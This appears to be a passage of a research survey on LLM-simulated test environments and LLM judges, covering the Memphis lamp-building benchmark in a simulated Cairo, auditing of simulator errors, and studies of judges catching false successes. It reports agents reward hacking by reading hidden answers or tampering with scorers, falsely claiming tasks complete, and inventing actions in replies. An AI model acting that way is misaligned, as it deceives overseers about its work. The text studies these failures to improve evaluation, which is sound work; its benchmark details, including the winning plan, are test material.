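In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), a model simulates Cairo for two working days, including the shops, the traffic and two workers who take instructions from the agent by chat. This requires it to stay convincing for longer than a simulated customer, which takes part in only one conversation. Ahmed and Khalil had another model check every reply the simulator gave, and published the findings for each trial along with the errors they discovered afterwards.

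The task is based on a real attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, managed two human workers in the real city for five shifts, with a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds. It tried to build as many USB desk lamps as it could and built two. Ahmed and Khalil turned the record into a simulated task with the same budget, one shift on a Thursday, another on the following Sunday, and a deadline of 17:00 that Sunday. A good plan is to buy small 12-volt lights on Thursday, have a technician wire them, buy every tall phone stand within reach, and assemble the lamps outside the client's door.

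### What the model plays and what the code decides

Sol is also the simulator. It works from a facts file that describes the shops, their stock and prices, the ride times and the technicians' terms. In the entry for one LED shop, the staff give evasive answers before they refer a worker to the technician next door. The file includes 23 businesses that the human workers or their AI manager dealt with. Where Ahmed and Khalil had no information from the real attempt, they drew values from ranges. The technician can therefore wire between 8 and 19 lights a day, depending on the seed, the number that fixes these random choices. The simulator also has a list of setbacks counted from the real chats, and it keeps notes on the state of the city and a timed log of events.

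Ordinary code tracks time and money, so an agent can't talk the simulator into an extra hour or a larger budget. The code also draws the workers' mistakes at random, and the simulator then acts them out.

At the end, a separate instance of Sol acts as the judge and counts the lamps. A lamp counts if the workers assembled it during the task and delivered it on time, and if it stands securely, has no bare wires and lights an A4-sized area of desk from above. The judge works out from the recorded parts and connections whether each lamp would light, and excludes doubtful ones. In one trial, an agent built thirteen lamps but scored zero because it had bought LED boards of unknown voltage and never lit a sample.

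The score is a count, so a false success can be partial. If a simulated shop sells two stands that the facts file doesn't allow, a score of nine may include two lamps that shouldn't count.

### Early versions that were too easy

In one early trial, the agent designed a lamp with card tubes. Nobody had tested the design, but in the simulated city it always worked. The simulator then had no figures for how often things go wrong, and the judge had no concrete standard for what counted as a lamp. Ahmed and Khalil fixed the first problem by counting setbacks in the real chats, such as late rides and unanswered calls, and giving the simulator their rates. They fixed the second by writing down the conditions a lamp has to meet.

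The simulated workers were also too competent. The real workers made mistakes, but the simulator produced no serious ones until the code began to sample them. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies that found a similar tendency in language models playing users. The models slip back into the role of a helpful assistant, and their cooperation makes the agents they test look better than they are.

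Random draws only partly solve this problem, because the code determines whether a mistake happens but the simulator determines its consequences. If a worker takes an unannounced detour but arrives only two minutes late, the mistake hardly affects the agent. The code can also contain errors. It drew one worker's mistakes at 0.65 per hour instead of the 0.76 given in the chats, so the worker made about 14% fewer mistakes than intended. This error is at least the same in every trial, and changing one number would fix it.

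### An audit of every trial

For each trial, a separate instance of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, read the agent's transcript, the simulator's notes, and the input and output of every call to the simulator. Each trial in the final round had 137 to 255 calls. The auditor had to find every place where the simulator or the judge had affected the outcome, for or against the agent, and estimate how likely each error was to have changed the lamp count. It then gave a fair range, meaning the counts the agent could have reached without those errors.

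A trial was "fair" if nothing outside the agent's control had changed the count, and "mostly fair" if the auditor named one possible error but thought it unlikely to have mattered. It was "partly fair" if an error had plausibly changed the count, and "not fair" if an error had probably changed it.

Ahmed and Khalil developed the simulator in rounds of ten trials, with Sol as the agent. Each round used the same five seeds, once with a page of hints about where to buy parts and who could wire them, and once without. They decided to stop at the first round that met three conditions:

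- No auditor judged that an error had probably changed a count.
- Every count lay within one lamp of its fair range.
- The auditors' expected counts were on average within half a lamp of the actual ones, for the trials with and without the hint separately.

The 18th round was the first to pass:

| Seed | Lamps without the hint | Lamps with the hint | Verdict without the hint | Verdict with the hint |
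|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | Fair | Fair |
| 11 | 0 | 7 | Fair | Partly fair |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | Fair | Fair |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | Mostly fair | Mostly fair |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | Fair | Fair |
| Mean | 1.0 | 9.2 | | |

In the partly fair trial, the technician next door refused three times to commit to another batch of lights, although the facts file allowed it. The agent then dropped a planned search for more stands. The auditor estimated a chance of about 45% that the refusals had left the agent with fewer lamps, and thought a fair trial could have produced a count anywhere from 7 to 11.

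Ahmed and Khalil later found a probable cause. The simulator recorded events without the rules that applied to each shop or person, and it sometimes treated details it had made up earlier as facts. They say this is the silent state drift that Liu and colleagues describe. In a newer version, the simulator quotes each fact it applies, but none of the published results use that version.

On seed 13 without the hint, the LED shop never referred the worker to the technician next door. The auditor estimated about a 25% chance that the agent lost one to three lamps because of this.

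Both errors hurt the agent. On average, the auditors expected more lamps than the agent delivered, by 0.30 per trial with the hint and 0.19 without it, so the final simulator was a little too hard when measured against the facts file.

The verdicts for this round are probably somewhat too favorable. If a simulator passes only some of the time, repeating the test until it passes selects a lucky round. Every fix was a general rule, but Ahmed and Khalil held no seeds back for a final check, so the simulator may also work better on these five seeds than on others.

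Three later rounds, with Opus 5.5 as the agent and the same simulator, provide a better test. Two met the conditions and one didn't. In the round that failed, a worker left a shop without being shown its last tall stand, and the auditor estimated a chance of about 60% that the agent missed a ninth lamp because of this.

### What a human reviewer accepted

A human reviewer checked four of the ten final audits and agreed with the verdict on three. The reviewer accepted 13 of the 19 findings in those four audits outright, including all 12 about inconsistencies, such as notes that contradict the log or money that doesn't match the accounts.

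The reviewer accepted only one of the six findings that the city had been too easy. In that case, the LED shop's staff leaked the referral to the technician by giving it to a worker at once, without the evasive answers that the facts file requires first. The same entry in the facts file produced the opposite error on seed 13, where the staff failed to give the referral at all.

Four of the five rejected findings were that the workers' randomly drawn mistakes had too little effect. The reviewer found that these included delays of 2 to 8 minutes, which were within the ranges counted from the real chats. In the fifth, the client brought delivered lamps back to the door so the workers could recheck them, which the reviewer considered plausible cooperation. The auditor had estimated a chance of 3% or less that any of the five had changed a count, so rejecting them hardly affects the scores.

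The auditor seems to have been too quick to call the city generous, which is the safer mistake when looking for false successes. But the one-in-six figure comes from a very small sample, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 56%. The reviewer also started from the auditor's findings and had help from another language model, which makes false alarms easier to find than errors the auditor missed. The reviewer confirmed no missed errors.

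The reviewer asked whether lamps should count when no worker had tested them under power. Ahmed and Khalil reply that the judge does the power test, and that the agent is told this in the task. This settles whether the lamps count under the rules, but the judge's "test" is only an inference from the parts list, and a real lamp can fail to light because of a bad joint that nobody recorded.

The remaining finding was the technician's refusal on seed 11. The reviewer agreed that the refusal was an error but called the 45% estimate speculative, because eight more lights would still have needed stands, assembly and testing.

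In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment in another field. They introduced flaws into a simulator of computer systems and built 29 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair had the same flaw and the same recommended design, but the flaw made the recommendation wrong in only one of them. In the other, it changed the simulator's predictions but the recommendation was still right. Always following the recommendation would therefore score 50%.

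Models often chose wrongly even after identifying the flaw. GPT-6 Sol scored 66%, although the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as high as it had with the unaltered simulator. The study included no Claude models, so it doesn't measure the auditor in Memphis, but it shows that a model can correctly identify an error and still misjudge its consequences. Hwang and colleagues could check each choice against the unaltered simulator. In Memphis, the closest equivalent would be to return to the first refusal, have the technician agree, and run the rest of the trial several times.

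### Technicians who were never late

The audits compared the simulator with the facts file, so they couldn't detect errors in the file itself. To check for those, Ahmed and Khalil had other instances of Opus go through the ten final trials and list every point where a setback could have occurred. They compared the rates of eight kinds of setback with those in the real chats. The 90% intervals overlapped for six of the eight.

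The other two kinds made the simulated city harder than the real one. All 44 long rides ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in reality, and a worker's first request for an item failed 83% of the time instead of 63%.

Missed promises to wire the lights were among the six kinds that seemed acceptable. Technicians or shops broke 3 of 5 such promises in the real attempt and 6 of 26 in the simulation. With only five promises in the real attempt, the real rate could be anywhere from 27% to 85%, which overlaps the simulated interval of 13% to 39%.

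The error was visible only in the details. All six broken promises came from the LED shop, which offered to wire the lights itself and withdrew the offer within an hour. The technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. In the facts file, the only late technician was the one across the city who had wired the lights in the real attempt. Every simulated technician should have been late about as often as the real technicians were.

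No audit could flag this error because a trial counted as fair if the simulator followed the facts file, and each punctual technician behaved exactly as the file specified. The error also favored the plan in the hint, which relies on the technician next door.

To estimate the effect of late technicians, Ahmed and Khalil replayed the timelines of the five hinted trials and made the technicians 30 to 60 minutes late in three cases out of five. A lamp was lost only if the delay pushed it past Sunday's deadline. The loss was about 0.2 lamps over the five trials, or 0.04 per trial, almost all of it on seed 10. In most cases the lamps had been ready for days before a worker came to collect them, so an hour's delay didn't matter.

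They also tried a harsher case, in which promises for the day of collection ran late at the same rate but by about two hours. The hinted trials in this case lost between 1.2 and 2.3 lamps each. Both estimates count only the first nine lamps in a trial, so they understate the loss for the two trials that delivered more.

The smaller figure depends on an optimistic reading of very little evidence. Only one of the three real delays was timed, and only until the shift ended, when the work was 30 to 45 minutes overdue. Another lasted several days, and the third ended in a broken promise. But all the real promises were for the same day, so they don't show whether work left for collection on a later day would be late as often. Ahmed and Khalil prefer the smaller estimate because no finished work in the real attempt was held up for as long as two hours. Even a loss of 2.3 lamps would leave the hinted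 average at 6.9, far above the 1.0 without the hint.

### How much simulator errors can change a score

Ahmed and Khalil also prove a limit on how far a score in the simulated city can be from the score the same agent would get in the real one. Let *h*_t be everything that has happened by step *t*, and *a*_t the agent's next action. The error *ε*(*h*_t, *a*_t) measures how much the simulator's possible responses differ from the real city's at that point. It is 0 if both give every response with the same probability, and 1 if they have no response in common. Then

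|*J*_real − *J*_sim| ≤ *R*_max × (E[*ε*(*h*_0, *a*_0)] + … + E[*ε*(*h*_{H−1}, *a*_{H−1})]),

where *J*_real and *J*_sim are the agent's average scores in the two cities, *R*_max is the highest possible score and *H* is the number of steps. E is an average over the situations this agent would meet in the real city. In words, the two scores can differ by at most the maximum score times the sum of the errors the agent can expect to meet.

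The proof runs the two cities side by side, with the same agent taking the same actions in both, and matches their responses whenever possible. At each step, the chance that the responses differ is *ε*. The two scores are equal unless the responses differ at some step, in which case the scores differ by at most *R*_max. Adding up these chances over the steps gives the bound.

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas and go back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Their bounds are usually very loose. If a trial has 200 steps and each has an error of 1%, the errors sum to 2, so the bound on the score's error is twice the maximum score, which is larger than any possible error.

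*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the problem to the way the usual proof adds up errors, as if the two worlds could keep diverging after they had already diverged completely. The paper instead tracks the share of probability on which the worlds still agree. In this example, that share is at least 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the score could be wrong by at most 87% of its maximum. This bound is below 100%, but still too loose to be much use.

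The technicians' lateness shows why the real effect can be much smaller than the bound. If a real technician is late 60% of the time and a simulated one never is, the simulation's error on a single promise is at least 0.6. Scores are capped at nine lamps, so this error adds at least 5.4 lamps to the bound. The loss measured in the replay was only 0.04 lamps because these agents had days to spare, whereas the bound assumes that any difference could ruin the whole trial.

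The bound is more useful for showing that an error matters more the more often the agent being tested encounters it. If the simulator wrongly makes technicians always punctual, the score of an agent that never hires one is no less accurate, while an agent whose whole plan depends on technicians is fully exposed to the error. An excellent average error rate over all the simulator's replies can therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of one agent's score, and the same simulator can favor one agent over another.

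Ahmed and Khalil divide *ε* into three parts. Estimation error comes from facts that the workers observed too few times, such as the five promises. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many. Coverage error comes from places and situations that the workers never saw, which the facts file fills in with values drawn from ranges. Bias is the simulator's departures from its own facts, and more real attempts don't reduce it. An audit that treats the facts file as the truth can find only bias.

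Training would make coverage error worse, because the agent would move toward situations that the real attempt never reached. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. They propose searching for the agent whose simulated score differs most from its real score, then correcting the simulator in the situations that agent reaches.

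In simple control tasks, their method reduced errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But it needs data from the real environment, which for Memphis would mean hiring workers in Cairo again. Ahmed and Khalil likewise expect that training an agent in Memphis would require new real attempts as the agent changed.

### Sol as agent, city and judge

In the final round, Sol directed the workers, simulated everyone they met and counted the lamps. A model might do better in a city whose replies resemble its own, or it might count its own lamps too leniently.

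Ahmed and Khalil ran Opus 5.5 as the agent in 30 trials to see whether Memphis was hard only for Sol, which still played the city and the judge. Without the hint, Opus delivered 2.2 lamps per trial, within Sol's range of 1.0 to 2.4 over three rounds of development. With the hint, Opus delivered 4.6, half of Sol's 9.2.

The gap with the hint may have arisen because Ahmed and Khalil had written the hint around Sol's mistakes, or because the two agents ran in different software. Sol's other two roles could also explain the gap, but less simply. Opus usually ran short of stands because it searched two or three districts and never sent a worker to the others that sold them. The hint includes a warning that stands are scarce but no guidance on where else to look. Opus's results also varied a great deal. On seed 13 with the hint, it delivered no lamps in one trial and twelve in each of the other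 two.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for favoritism more directly. It reran three agents on 38 conversational tasks after changing the model that played both the simulated user and the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 came first whether Opus itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 played both roles. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude in those roles, GPT-5.4's own score fell by 13 percentage points while the other two agents lost 25 on average, which could be a sign of favoritism. But when Gemini replaced Claude, Gemini's score fell slightly more than the others'. The same test in Memphis would mean having Opus play the city for both agents.

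The auditor poses a similar problem, since instances of Opus also audited the trials in which Opus was the agent. They judged 24 of Opus's 30 trials fair, compared with seven of Sol's ten. *GAUGE* (2026) found that an earlier Opus model, as a judge, favored Claude agents by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge. An auditor has a narrower task than a judge who gives scores, because it has to point to a specific reply and a specific fact. But such a preference could still affect whether it blames the agent or the city for a missing lamp.

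## How far a separate LLM judge can catch false success

However capable the model, a judge can't find an error that leaves no trace in what it reads. The auditor in Memphis could compare every reply from the simulator with the facts file, but most judges see far less. PAPRIKA's judge saw only the hidden answer and the agent's latest message, so it missed the Camagüey leak in the simulator's previous reply.

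### What a judge can find at each level of access

Suppose a judge reviews a win that the simulator has declared. Whether it can find an error depends on the kind of error and on what the judge has to read:

| Error | Agent's last message and the hidden answer | Whole trajectory, without the hidden answer | Trajectory, hidden answer, rules and system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "Goal reached" | Usually | Sometimes, if the agent clearly never made a guess | Usually |
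| Explicit leak | No | Usually | Usually |
| Implicit leak | No | Rarely | Sometimes, if the rules list what the simulator may reveal |
| Error in the reference facts | No | Only if it contradicts general knowledge | Rarely, because the judge takes the facts as correct |

In the gloves game, a judge given only the last message and the answer can catch a wrong "Goal reached" but not an earlier leak. If it has the whole conversation, it can notice that the word first appeared in a simulator message, even if it hasn't been told the answer.

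Implicit leaks, such as the simulated patient's "café-au-lait spots", are hard to find even with full access. They are easier to find when there is a real conversation to compare against. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) checks its simulated users separately from the agent. By its standard, a conversation that sounds natural can still be invalid because the simulated user supplied information the original user never gave.

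Giving the judge reference facts can make its verdict worse if those facts are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which a faulty import labeled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge relied on the label and marked the report as an error. This was a false failure, but a wrong label can cause a false success in the same way. The audits in Memphis likewise accepted the technicians who were never late.

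### The same judge with and without the steps

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured the effect of a judge's access by showing the same model different parts of the same attempts. The customer-support environment was written in code, so the errors were the agent's and not a simulator's. A script handled refund requests correctly, and a program then copied the runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, all with known labels. The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model.

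Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. When the judge saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each kind. That looks like partial detection, but the judge was reading exactly the same text as in the clean run, and it flagged the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore reports the difference

Δ = (flag rate on faulty runs) − (flag rate on the clean runs they came from),

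which was zero for all four kinds. When the judge saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

Full access didn't help with every fault. In one kind, the agent added an invented claim to its reply, for example that it had also canceled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge had all the evidence it needed to catch the four invented claims, but it caught only one of them every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

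Instructing the judge to assess only the reply also lowered Δ for the four reply-preserving faults from 1.00 to 0.69, even though the judge saw every step.

Inserted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When Qwen2.5-14B played the agent, a coded check found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the judge with full access flagged only six of those runs. The other seven all ended with a reply that read as if the agent had resolved the case.

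A judge can also notice an error without anyone acting on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent in commercial use. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic quality gate stopped none of the conversations. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125.

Most of these notes concerned the cart or the order confirmation, but the judge's form had only three categories, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the form, only crashes and a few fixed rules. If a judge's form has no category for "the simulator revealed the answer", a leak could likewise be filed under an unrelated category and missed.

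### When the conversation leaves out the evidence

Some errors do not show up even in a complete transcript. *Agent World Model* (2026) gives an example in which a tool-calling error leads an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. These calls succeed, so a judge reading the conversation could easily accept the result. Database snapshots show that the intended event never changed.

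*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge without such records could detect reward hacking. The environments were coded, with files, programs and automatic scoring, and the hacks included reading hidden answers and interfering with the scorer. The judge received the task, the agent's trajectory and the outcome, and had to say whether the agent had cheated. The paper reports using 40 trajectories from 26 tasks, with three trials for each, but its percentages fit 40 hacked and 40 honest trajectories better than 40 in total.

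The model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over the three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough evidence. A lack of evidence may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the result, because with equal numbers of hacked and honest runs, a coin toss would be right half the time. Something in the trajectories must have misled the model, perhaps because honest agents also explore files and tests in ways that look suspicious.

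The full BenchShield system also uses records from the machine running the test, such as which files were used in scoring and where the reward came from. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right on 121 of those 126 (96%). If the 18 runs without a verdict count as errors, its accuracy is 84%. The gain can't be credited to the records alone, because the system also applies formal rules and uses six specialized model reviewers, and the two tests covered different sets of runs.

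Simulated environments have similar records, namely the simulator's prompt, its notes and the log of its calls, which a judge can read without special equipment. But the notes are less reliable than an operating system's list of files, because the simulator writes them itself and can record an event that never happened. A judge that relies on such a note will treat the event as real.

A judge that knows the task's requirements still needs records of what happened. Advani (2026) collected τ²-bench attempts in which the agent claimed to have finished but the database showed that it had not (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*). If a judge's verdict were used as the success signal, each of these claims that the judge accepted would be a false success.

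Advani tested how well five judges could tell these attempts from real successes. The measure was the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, and 0.63 when given the full task specification. When it could flag 10% of attempts for review, it found 13% of the false claims, compared with the 10% that random selection would find on average. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

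A judge is itself a language model, so the text an agent writes can sway its verdict.

### Tests on errors by the simulator

These experiments tested judges on the agent's errors, but few studies have tested them directly on the simulator's errors. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on simulated software tools, such as a flight-booking service played by a language model. The judge read the tool's specification, the agent's call and the simulated reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. It was right in 680 of 698 cases (97%).

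The headline figure is less informative than it looks because the simulator's replies were about 98% correct in 498 of the cases, so a judge that approved everything would have scored about 98% on them. The other 200 cases are a better test, because Castellani and colleagues deliberately made most of those replies wrong and checked the labels by hand. The judge made only three mistakes on them.

This is strong evidence that a judge can check one reply against a written specification, but weaker evidence for long conversations, where the judge must also track what happened earlier. The researchers had also refined the judge on hand-made examples of difficult errors.

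Judges do less well when the simulator has to hide what it knows. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated schoolchildren who help teachers practice. A simulated third-grader instructed to keep making a particular subtraction mistake might solve the problem correctly instead. This resembles an implicit leak, because the reply is natural and true but draws on knowledge the character shouldn't have.

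Xu and colleagues recreated such moments with several models playing the child. Four judges read each new reply along with the child's assigned knowledge and decided whether the reply went beyond it. At least three of the four agreed in 86% of cases. When people reviewed about 200 of those cases, they agreed with the majority in only 81%, even though the judges had the child's assigned knowledge to check against.

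### Agreement on the examples used for tuning

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until its verdicts match human ones on a set of examples, but the match can be much worse on new cases. Wahi tuned a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. It matched the reference score exactly for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The full set includes the 15 tuning examples, so the drop looks smaller than it is. The percentages correspond to 12 matches among the 15 tuning examples and 28 among all 54 directories, so the other 39 directories had 16 matches, or 41%.

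Overfitting may not explain all of this drop. Senior engineers had scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39, so some mismatches may be that model's errors. Matching a score exactly on a five-point scale is also harder than giving a correct yes-or-no verdict on a win. The result therefore doesn't predict how well a judge of guessing games would do, but it's a good reason to test one on examples that weren't used to write its instructions.

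### Errors the judge shares with the simulator

When the same model plays both simulator and judge, as in PAPRIKA, the second call may repeat the first one's mistake. The share of simulator errors that survive is

P(judge accepts | simulator is wrong),

which can be much higher than the judge's overall error rate. A judge might be wrong about 5% of all replies but about half of the replies that the simulator also gets wrong. It would then look 95% accurate and still let half of the simulator's errors through.

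*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when models graded answers to test questions. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own provider. Agreement between related models therefore isn't independent confirmation, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also notes.

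Using models from several companies only partly helps. The four judges of the simulated schoolchildren came from three companies. If their errors were independent and each judge were right 81% of the time, at least three would also agree in 86% of cases, but that majority would be right 97% of the time. People agreed with the actual majority in only 81% of the cases they reviewed. Either the judges made many of the same mistakes or they applied different standards from the human reviewers, and adding more judges of the same kind would fix neither problem.

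Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured shared error in a different setting. Six models played survey respondents from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers to 60 questions with real survey results. The six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors. Disagreement among the models can't reveal this shared error, because they are all wrong in the same direction.

Human data could reveal the error that the models share. Zerhoudi estimated it from real answers in seven of the countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while the models disagreed with one another exactly as much as before. The 58% applies to opinion surveys, and the figure for leaks or wrong verdicts could be quite different.

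*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a conversation test whose rules require the simulated user, the agent and the judge to come from different model families. In the main experiments, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user, judged whether the agent had helped the user reach the goal, and was also one of the 17 tested agents. The judge didn't obviously favor its own model, giving it a completion rate of 80% on the harder set of users, compared with 86% for a smaller Gemini model. Gong and colleagues also ran a comparison with a DeepSeek model as the judge.

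Reusing a model as the judge is probably less harmful for some errors than for others. A model that has a fact wrong will usually still have it wrong when judging. But the Camagüey leak wasn't a factual mistake, and the same model might well recognize it if given the whole conversation and asked whether anyone had revealed the answer.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate judge makes many false accusations when false successes are rare. Suppose that 1.5% of claimed successes are false, and that the judge rejects 80% of the false ones and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claimed successes:

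- 150 are false, of which the judge rejects 120 and accepts 30.
- 9,850 are honest, of which the judge rejects about 493 and accepts about 9,357.

The judge catches most of the false successes, leaving 30 among the 9,387 attempts it accepts, or about 0.3%. But only 120 of its 613 rejections are correct, or about one in five.

In general, if *π* is the share of claimed successes that are false, *s* the share of those the judge rejects, and *f* the share of honest ones it rejects, then the share of rejections that are right is

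*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

If 30% of the claimed successes were false, as might happen on tasks too hard for the agent, 87% of the same judge's rejections would be right. However, more of the attempts it accepted would be false, about 8%.

The cost of the wrong rejections depends on what happens to the rejected attempts. Suppose the 10,000 claimed successes came from 20,000 attempts and the other 10,000 were real failures. The true success rate is 49.25%:

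| Treatment of claimed successes | Measured success rate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all of them, without a judge | 50.0% | +0.75 |
| Drop the rejected attempts from the count | 48.4% | −0.8 |
| Count the rejected attempts as failures | 46.9% | −2.3 |

Counting the judge's rejections as failures removes 120 false successes but creates 493 false failures, which makes the measured success rate about three times as inaccurate as it would be without a judge. With these numbers, the judge would make the rate more accurate only if it rejected fewer than about 1.8% of honest attempts.

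Few studies test enough honest attempts to establish such a low false-alarm rate. Mohammadi's judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

Someone who knows *s* and *f* can correct the count afterwards. If the judge rejects a share *r* of the claimed successes, the share that is really false is

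*π* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Zhang and colleagues discuss it for their ordering agent. In the example, *r* is 6.1% and the formula gives back 1.5%. But the result depends on the small difference between *r* and *f*. A researcher who estimated *f* at 4% instead of 5% would conclude that 2.8% of the successes were false, and one who estimated it at 6% would conclude that 0.2% were. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 attempts already known to be honest.

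In training, dropping the rejected attempts is usually the less harmful mistake. It removes about 5% of the agent's honest successes from the training data, which hardly matters if the judge's errors are random. But if the judge always rejects "a glove" when the answer is "gloves", all successes with that wording disappear. Counting the rejections as failures is worse, because training then makes correct behavior less likely. A judge that filters training data over many rounds also shapes what the agent learns, as happened with the agent that steered users away from booking.

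A third option is to have people read the rejected attempts before deciding. In the example, they would read 613 attempts to find 120 false successes. They would have to read about 8,000 randomly chosen claimed successes to find as many, so the judge is useful even though most of its rejections are wrong. However, the 30 false successes it accepted stay in the data unless people also read a sample of the accepted attempts.

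## Strict output matching, stronger simulators and state kept in code

Designers can prevent some simulator errors instead of leaving a judge to find them. The simplest way is to limit what the simulator can output.

### What three permitted replies can convey

PAPRIKA's code accepts only "yes", "no" and "Goal reached" in twenty questions, so no reply can contain the word "gloves". The rule also limits how much a reply can tell the agent. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the simulator gives reply *i* with probability *p*_i, a reply conveys on average at most

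*H* = −Σ *p*_i log₂ *p*_i

bits. With three replies, *H* is largest when all three are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Real games stay below this because "Goal reached" is rare. If the simulator says yes 40% of the time, no 55% and "Goal reached" 5%, a reply conveys at most 1.22 bits.

This limit holds whatever the agent writes, so it applies to manipulation as well as slips. In guess my city, however, a single reply can name the city. If the 185 test cities are equally likely, that reply gives the agent about 7.5 bits, and the agent would need at least eight yes-or-no answers to be sure of learning as much.

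But the limit doesn't stop a false "yes" or a premature "Goal reached". Code could prevent the second error if the agent submitted its guess in a separate field and a program compared it with the answer. But the program would reject "a glove" unless the designer had listed every acceptable wording, so this check would replace some false successes with false failures.

Free-form tasks can't use such a short list without becoming different tasks. A ten-digit phone number like John Smith's contains up to 33.2 bits, so a customer who could only say yes or no would need as many as 34 replies to convey it. A real customer would just read it out. The agent would also have to guess what was wrong with the refrigerator instead of asking the customer to describe the fault, so the task would test guessing rather than customer service.

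### A fixed list of answers

A designer can also restrict what the simulated user knows and leave its wording free. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) did this in *AppWorld-UL* for 516 tasks in a coded imitation of nine everyday apps, including Amazon and Spotify. They started from tasks an agent could solve alone and removed or changed details, so they knew exactly what the agent would have to ask. In one task, the agent has to order items for the user's brother, but the money he sent doesn't match the total price. The simulated user can explain that the brother forgot to mention a shredder.

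Each simulated user has a short list of such questions and answers. The simulator checks whether the agent's question matches an entry. If it does, the simulator paraphrases the answer. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself." *VitaBench 2.0* similarly fixes in advance the extra information that its simulated user may give on request.

Even with a list, the simulator can still reveal an entry too early. An experiment with a GPT-5.5 agent gives an upper bound on the effect. The agent solved 41.8% of the tasks when it had to ask, 78.1% when it had the whole list from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. A user who revealed everything at once could therefore nearly double the agent's success rate.

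The main score guards against this by also requiring that the agent asked every necessary question. However, the simulator's own matching determines which questions count as asked. If the simulator wrongly matches a vague question to an entry, the agent gets both the answer and credit for asking.

### Predicting what an action changes

Where neither restriction is practical, a designer can try a better model. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu and colleagues tested how well models can simulate software, using 400 tool calls from 167 small coded environments. The simulator receives the environment's current state, the agent's call and the code that implements the call, and must predict the reply to the agent and every change to the stored data. The real program supplies the correct result.

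The seven models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. When a call changed nothing, they got the resulting state right 99% to 100% of the time. When it changed something, they did so only 10% to 23% of the time. A larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, gave a similar picture:

| Changes made by the call | Correct states, worst model | Correct states, best model |
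|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 | 6% | 24% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |

The original set shows a similar recovery at seven changes. Liu and colleagues attribute it to repetitive operations, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar.

In some errors, the models made things up. One call added three wildlife observations made about 12 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 wrongly reported invalid latitudes. When another call requested an analysis of Toyota's stock, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported two analyses and made up the results for Sony. It also replied that a task was already complete when its prompt listed the task as "in progress".

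Unreported changes are harder to notice. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in at least half of the cases where they got the state wrong. An agent would see no sign of the error until a later action depended on the missing change.

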